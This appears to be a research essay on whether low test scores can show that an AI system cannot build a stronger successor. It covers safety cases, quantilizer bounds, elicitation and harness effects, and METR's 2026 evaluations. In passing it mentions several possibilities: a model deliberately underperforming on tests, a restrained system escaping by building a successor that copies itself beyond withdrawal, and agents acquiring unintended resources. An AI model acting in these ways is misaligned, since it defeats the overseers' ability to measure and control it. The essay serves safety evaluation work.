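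None of these definitions includes a benchmark score. Google DeepMind's definition gives the earliest warning, because a model can meet it before anyone uses the model for research. But the company then has to infer the model's potential from tests, which raises problems of validity.

Applying OpenAI's threshold requires estimating how useful an imaginary human assistant would be. OpenAI's data on interventions are relevant to this estimate because an excellent mid-career engineer wouldn't normally need help with most half-day tasks. Its figures on tokens and agent-workdays are much less relevant.

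Anthropic's threshold is closest to what forecasters want to know, and it doesn't depend on whether any particular test is valid. But the company can confirm that the threshold has been crossed only after progress has sped up. The threshold is also hard to apply because it refers to progress in 2018–2024, whereas METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was already faster in METR's baseline period than in the earlier one, a growth rate of 1.9 times that baseline would be well over twice the 2018–2024 rate. METR also thinks growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

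Informed people can therefore read the same evidence differently. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement in which he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the threshold.

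## Can a low score show that a system cannot build a stronger successor?

A company that claims its AI system is below such a threshold has to show that the system lacks an ability, and so does an operator who relies on a mild optimizer being weak. Both usually offer a low test score as evidence, which safety researchers call an inability argument. This argument is normally part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) consider inability the simplest and best understood reason to expect that a system won't do something.

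For successor-building, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any system that can build a stronger successor can do this task.
2. The evaluators brought out the best performance the system is capable of.
3. The system failed the task.
4. Therefore, the system can't build a stronger successor.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so any doubt has to be about the premises.

*Safety Cases* (2024) gives a longer version for dangerous abilities in general. A red team, which thinks like an attacker, lists the ways an AI system could cause unacceptable harm. It then designs proxy tasks that the system would have to manage to cause that harm. The system has to fail these tasks even after developers have fine-tuned it to succeed, and it has to stay incapable as it learns or people modify it in use. The argument also assumes that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users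 and the AI system are, which gets harder to defend as systems improve.

### Necessary and sufficient tasks

A task is necessary if every system that can build a stronger successor can do it, and sufficient if only those systems can do it. Failing a necessary task is strong evidence that a system cannot build a stronger successor, and passing a sufficient task is strong evidence that it can, but most benchmark tasks are neither necessary nor sufficient.

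| Test | Necessary for building a successor? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle-style engineering | No. A system can train language models well and know nothing about medical images | No |
| Running supplied research code | Nearly, if the successor needs new weights | No |
| Rebuilding a paper from scratch | No, if working code is available | No |
| Improving a small model from end to end | Nearly, if the pass mark is any real improvement. No, if it is a professional release | Only for a successor stronger than that small model |

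End-to-end tests come closest to providing sufficient evidence that a system can build a stronger successor, because a trained model that beats its reference system is an example of that ability. But the example covers only the reference system and scale tested.

Whether a task is necessary also depends on how the system would build a successor. A quantilizer that writes a short program to pick the top plan every time doesn't have to train anything, so it could fail every training task and still build a successor this way. Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest ways to cause harm, because a system that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. For successor-building, the easiest ways are probably to put an existing model into a program that searches harder, or to fine-tune a downloaded model with a published recipe. Current agents can do both, so an inability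 argument about a frontier agent can only support a narrower claim, for example that the agent can't build a system better than the best existing ones.

Evaluators may also fail to think of a route. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) deals with systems that secretly pursue their own goals. It asks evaluators to list all the relevant abilities and test each one, but concedes that no agreed procedure can ensure the list is complete. Goemans and colleagues have the same problem with new kinds of cyberattack, and propose monitoring the system after release and revising the safety case if something new turns up. This is less reassuring for successors, because a successor that has copied itself to other machines may be impossible to withdraw.

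An operator might argue instead that a system can't build a successor because it has no GPUs. This claim is about opportunity, and it may not stay true, since a highly autonomous system could obtain resources nobody meant to give it.

Since hardly any task is strictly necessary, it is more realistic to ask how often a system with the ability would fail the test anyway. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 30% chance that a system has the ability, and that systems without it fail the test 90% of the time. If systems with the ability fail only 5% of the time, then after a failure the chance is

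$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.05}{0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 2\%$$

If systems with the ability fail 40% of the time, perhaps because the harness suits them badly, the chance falls only to 16%.

A recent METR test included a skill that is more plausibly necessary than most. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A system that improves itself over many generations will need new tests once it has outgrown the old ones, so this failure is evidence against a long, unaided loop of self-improvement. It is much weaker evidence against building a single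 successor, because a system can use existing benchmarks to do that.

### Was the system tested at its best?

Zhou and colleagues ran four open-weight models in two harnesses, and the same model often got very different scores on their index.

| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 0.656 | 0.373 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.607 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.487 | 0.697 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.599 | 0.624 |

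Neither harness is better for all four models, so evaluators can't solve the problem by using one good harness for everything. Kimi K3's totals in the two harnesses are nearly equal, but it did better in Claude Code on three tasks and in Codex on two. Taking the better result on each task raises its index to about 0.70.

About half of GLM 5.3's gap comes from two tasks on which it produced nothing valid in Codex. On one of them, writing a coding harness, it used 13 cents' worth of model calls in Codex and delivered no harness. In Claude Code it used $4.67 worth and reached 79% of the human-built reference's score. The zero in Codex therefore shows only that the agent stopped almost immediately, not that it is unable to write a harness. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the differences, but anyone claiming that the model lacks the ability would also have to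 rule out chance.

The score also depends on the budget and on how much of it the agent chooses to use. Higher reasoning effort generally raised scores in Chi and colleagues' tests, and in Zhou and colleagues' inference task, GPT-6.1 Sol beat the human-built engine only at the highest of five effort settings. Opus 5.5 was told to use all 12 hours, but its four runs below maximum effort stopped after 3.8 to 10.9 hours, and the longer it worked, the better its engine was.

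Fine-tuning can reveal still more. Gao and colleagues more than doubled a model's PostTrainBench score by training it on recorded sessions of such work. But fine-tuning can also hide an ability if the examples show the wrong approach. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes a hypothetical model that solves physics problems best by writing simulations. If evaluators fine-tune it only on pen-and-paper derivations, it will stop writing simulations and its score will understate what it can do.

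Evaluators must also consider that a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers can't yet reliably prevent.

All these effects lower the measured score. Barring luck and cheating, the score is therefore a lower limit on what the system can do, and better elicitation can only raise it. Nobody knows by how much, because harnesses and prompting techniques keep improving after the test is over.

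### Average scores and best attempts

Benchmarks usually report an average over attempts, but a system needs to succeed only once to build a stronger successor. A system that succeeds in only 2% of attempts still has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts.

A low average score also doesn't show that an agent cannot build a stronger successor. Suppose the models an agent trains score 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a model needs 60 to beat the reference system. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about one model in 44 will reach 60. But if the agent trains 100 models and keeps the best, that model will score about 65 on average.

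The agent has to recognise the best model to benefit from this. If its own test has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the model it picks will score about 53, and if the correlation is zero, the model will score 40. Agents often judge their own work badly, but successors are easier to compare than most research because the agent can run them all on an existing benchmark. A person or a simple program could also pick the model. An operator therefore needs to know how good the best few results are, which is hard to infer from an average.

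### What a mild optimizer would require

A quantilizer selects from the best results. Its base distribution is the set of actions that its trusted source might produce, with their probabilities. In the example above, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would typically produce a model that scores about 67.

Taylor's bound, which limits a quantilizer's expected cost to 1/q times that of its trusted source, also limits the risk that it builds a stronger successor. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything except a fraction $q$ of the probability and scales up what is left, so no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

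$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

Now let the cost be 1 if an action builds a stronger successor and 0 if it doesn't. The expected cost is then simply the probability of building one:

$$P_Q(\text{successor}) \;\le\; \frac{P_D(\text{successor})}{q}$$

If q = 0.01, this probability stays below 1% only when the base rate is at most 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

The worst case is quite plausible here. If 100 of a million equally likely actions would build a stronger successor, and those 100 are scattered evenly through the ranking, the quantilizer's chance of picking one is still 1 in 10,000. But a stronger successor could be very good at achieving the objective, so all 100 may rank among the best 10,000 actions, which would raise the chance to 1 in 100. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes the chance that a quantilizer does something extreme as minuscule, which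 is right only if the base distribution contains very few such actions.

A cleverer selection rule won't help. *When to use quantilization* goes through Taylor's proofs that no rule that favours high-scoring actions as strongly as the quantilizer has a better guarantee, and that the quantilizer achieves the most among rules with the same limit on how much more likely any action can become. The essay also explains that the guarantee fails if unforeseen side effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, because the good ones can mask the bad ones in the average. That problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no event such as building a successor.

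#### How many tests would that take?

Suppose that the base distribution is an existing AI agent's own behaviour. The operator can then estimate the base rate by running the agent many times and counting successors. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is approximately

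$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ruling out a success rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs with no successes. Zhou and colleagues used roughly 350 GPU-hours for each agent they evaluated. If each run used that much, 30,000 runs would take 10.5 million GPU-hours, or about six weeks on 10,000 GPUs. If the agent cost as much to run as Opus 5.5 did, the model calls would cost nearly $13 million on top of the GPU time.

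| q | Highest acceptable base rate | Runs without a success | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the base distribution) | 1 in 100 | 300 | 105,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.05 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10.5 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 105 million |

This is an illustration rather than a proposal for a real test. It makes several assumptions, and most of them are generous:

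- 350 GPU-hours are enough to build a stronger successor if the agent can do it at all. A real attempt would probably need far more.
- The runs are independent, and the chance of success is the same in each.
- The agent has the same harness, tools and kind of task in the test as in use.
- The evaluators recognise every stronger successor, including one that is only a small program.
- The quantilizer acts once.

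MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A quantilizer that acts 100 times with a 1% risk each time has a 63% chance of building a successor at least once. To keep the total risk near 1%, the base rate would have to be about 1 in a million, and the test would take three million runs.

The operator can save a lot of computing by measuring separately how often the agent tries to build a successor and how often it succeeds when it tries. If it tries in at most one ordinary task in 1,000 and succeeds in at most one attempt in ten, the base rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The operator could support the first limit by observing 3,000 ordinary tasks with no attempts, and the second by telling the agent to build a successor 30 times and seeing it fail every time. Two 95% limits together give only about 90% confidence, but the 30 runs would take about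 10,500 GPU-hours, a thousandth of the original computing time.

But this saving comes from the agent's habits, so the argument no longer depends only on weakness. It also fails for the most worrying kind of quantilizer, an agent that does machine-learning engineering. Such an agent trains models all day, so an evaluator would struggle to say which of its ordinary tasks count as attempts.

### Precursors, margins and repeated tests

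Since 30,000 full-scale runs are impractical, evaluators rely on cheaper evidence.

One approach is to test precursors, which are easier tasks that a builder would have to manage first. A system that can't get a supplied training program to run, or can't tell that its new model is worse than the old one, is probably far from building a strong successor. Such tasks can take minutes, so evaluators can run hundreds of attempts in several harnesses. But precursors can only rule out the ability in weak systems. Frontier agents now run supplied research code almost without fail, and passing a precursor is little evidence of how close a system is to building a strong successor.

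If an agent never completes a project, evaluators can also split the project into stages that the agent sometimes passes. An agent that passes each of four stages 10% of the time, given success at the earlier stages, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the project. A few hundred runs of each stage would be enough to estimate this chance roughly. But as in other component tests, evaluators usually have to supply the inputs to a late stage, which makes the estimate less reliable. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* cites one such estimate and a published critique of it.

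Another approach is to leave a safety margin by assuming the system is considerably more capable than its score indicates. METR did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated the model's time horizon aggressively over the next six months and concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held. METR could not rule out a break in the trend, for example from a new algorithm, and it relied partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation.

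A hypothetical model has a 50% time horizon of five hours. To allow a margin, its operator assumes that a better harness could double this and that six months of progress could multiply it by a further 2.8, based on a doubling every four months. The adjusted time horizon is about 28 hours. If a stronger successor takes a skilled person at least 170 hours to build, the model still seems to fall short by a factor of six.

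However, this horizon is based on a 50% success rate, and an operator cares about much rarer successes. If each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third, a model with a 28-hour horizon would still complete about a quarter of 170-hour tasks. Measurement uncertainty can also exceed the whole margin, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The third approach is to repeat the tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* recommends testing at regular steps in general capability, so that no model is much stronger than the last one tested. If a model then scores below the trend, evaluators need to investigate, because the low score may come from a fault in the test. A result can also go out of date without any change to the model's weights, as when GPT-5 scored much higher on CORE-Bench in a different harness.

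Outsiders can repeat tests only on the models they can use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. In that period, a low score for the company's best public model would have been poor evidence about what its best model overall could do.

### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It also concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based both claims of inability on imperfect, indirect evidence that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, rather than on a failed test.

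This argument also assumes that the best existing models were themselves far from automating AI research. That was reasonable in June, when agents still failed at open research questions and people still directed the work at every leading laboratory. METR also took some care over elicitation. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex harness, and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

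Evidence from the autumn mostly supports the judgement. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR found in November that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the key stages of model training. METR reached this finding at Anthropic, which had newer models than GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding isn't conclusive, since METR acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence it saw there had several plausible interpretations.

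The same assessment shows that the June judgement rules out little. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that worked mainly as assistants, so a model can be unable to fully automate research and still speed it up a great deal. For the operator of a mild optimizer, full automation is far too high a threshold, because a restrained system could escape its restraint by building something much more modest.

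Inability arguments will also stop working for more and more systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rely on them, but if capabilities keep growing, developers will eventually have to argue that a system won't use a dangerous ability to cause unacceptable harm. For a quantilizer, they would have to show that its trusted source would almost never choose to build an unrestrained successor, which an inability argument was supposed to make unnecessary.
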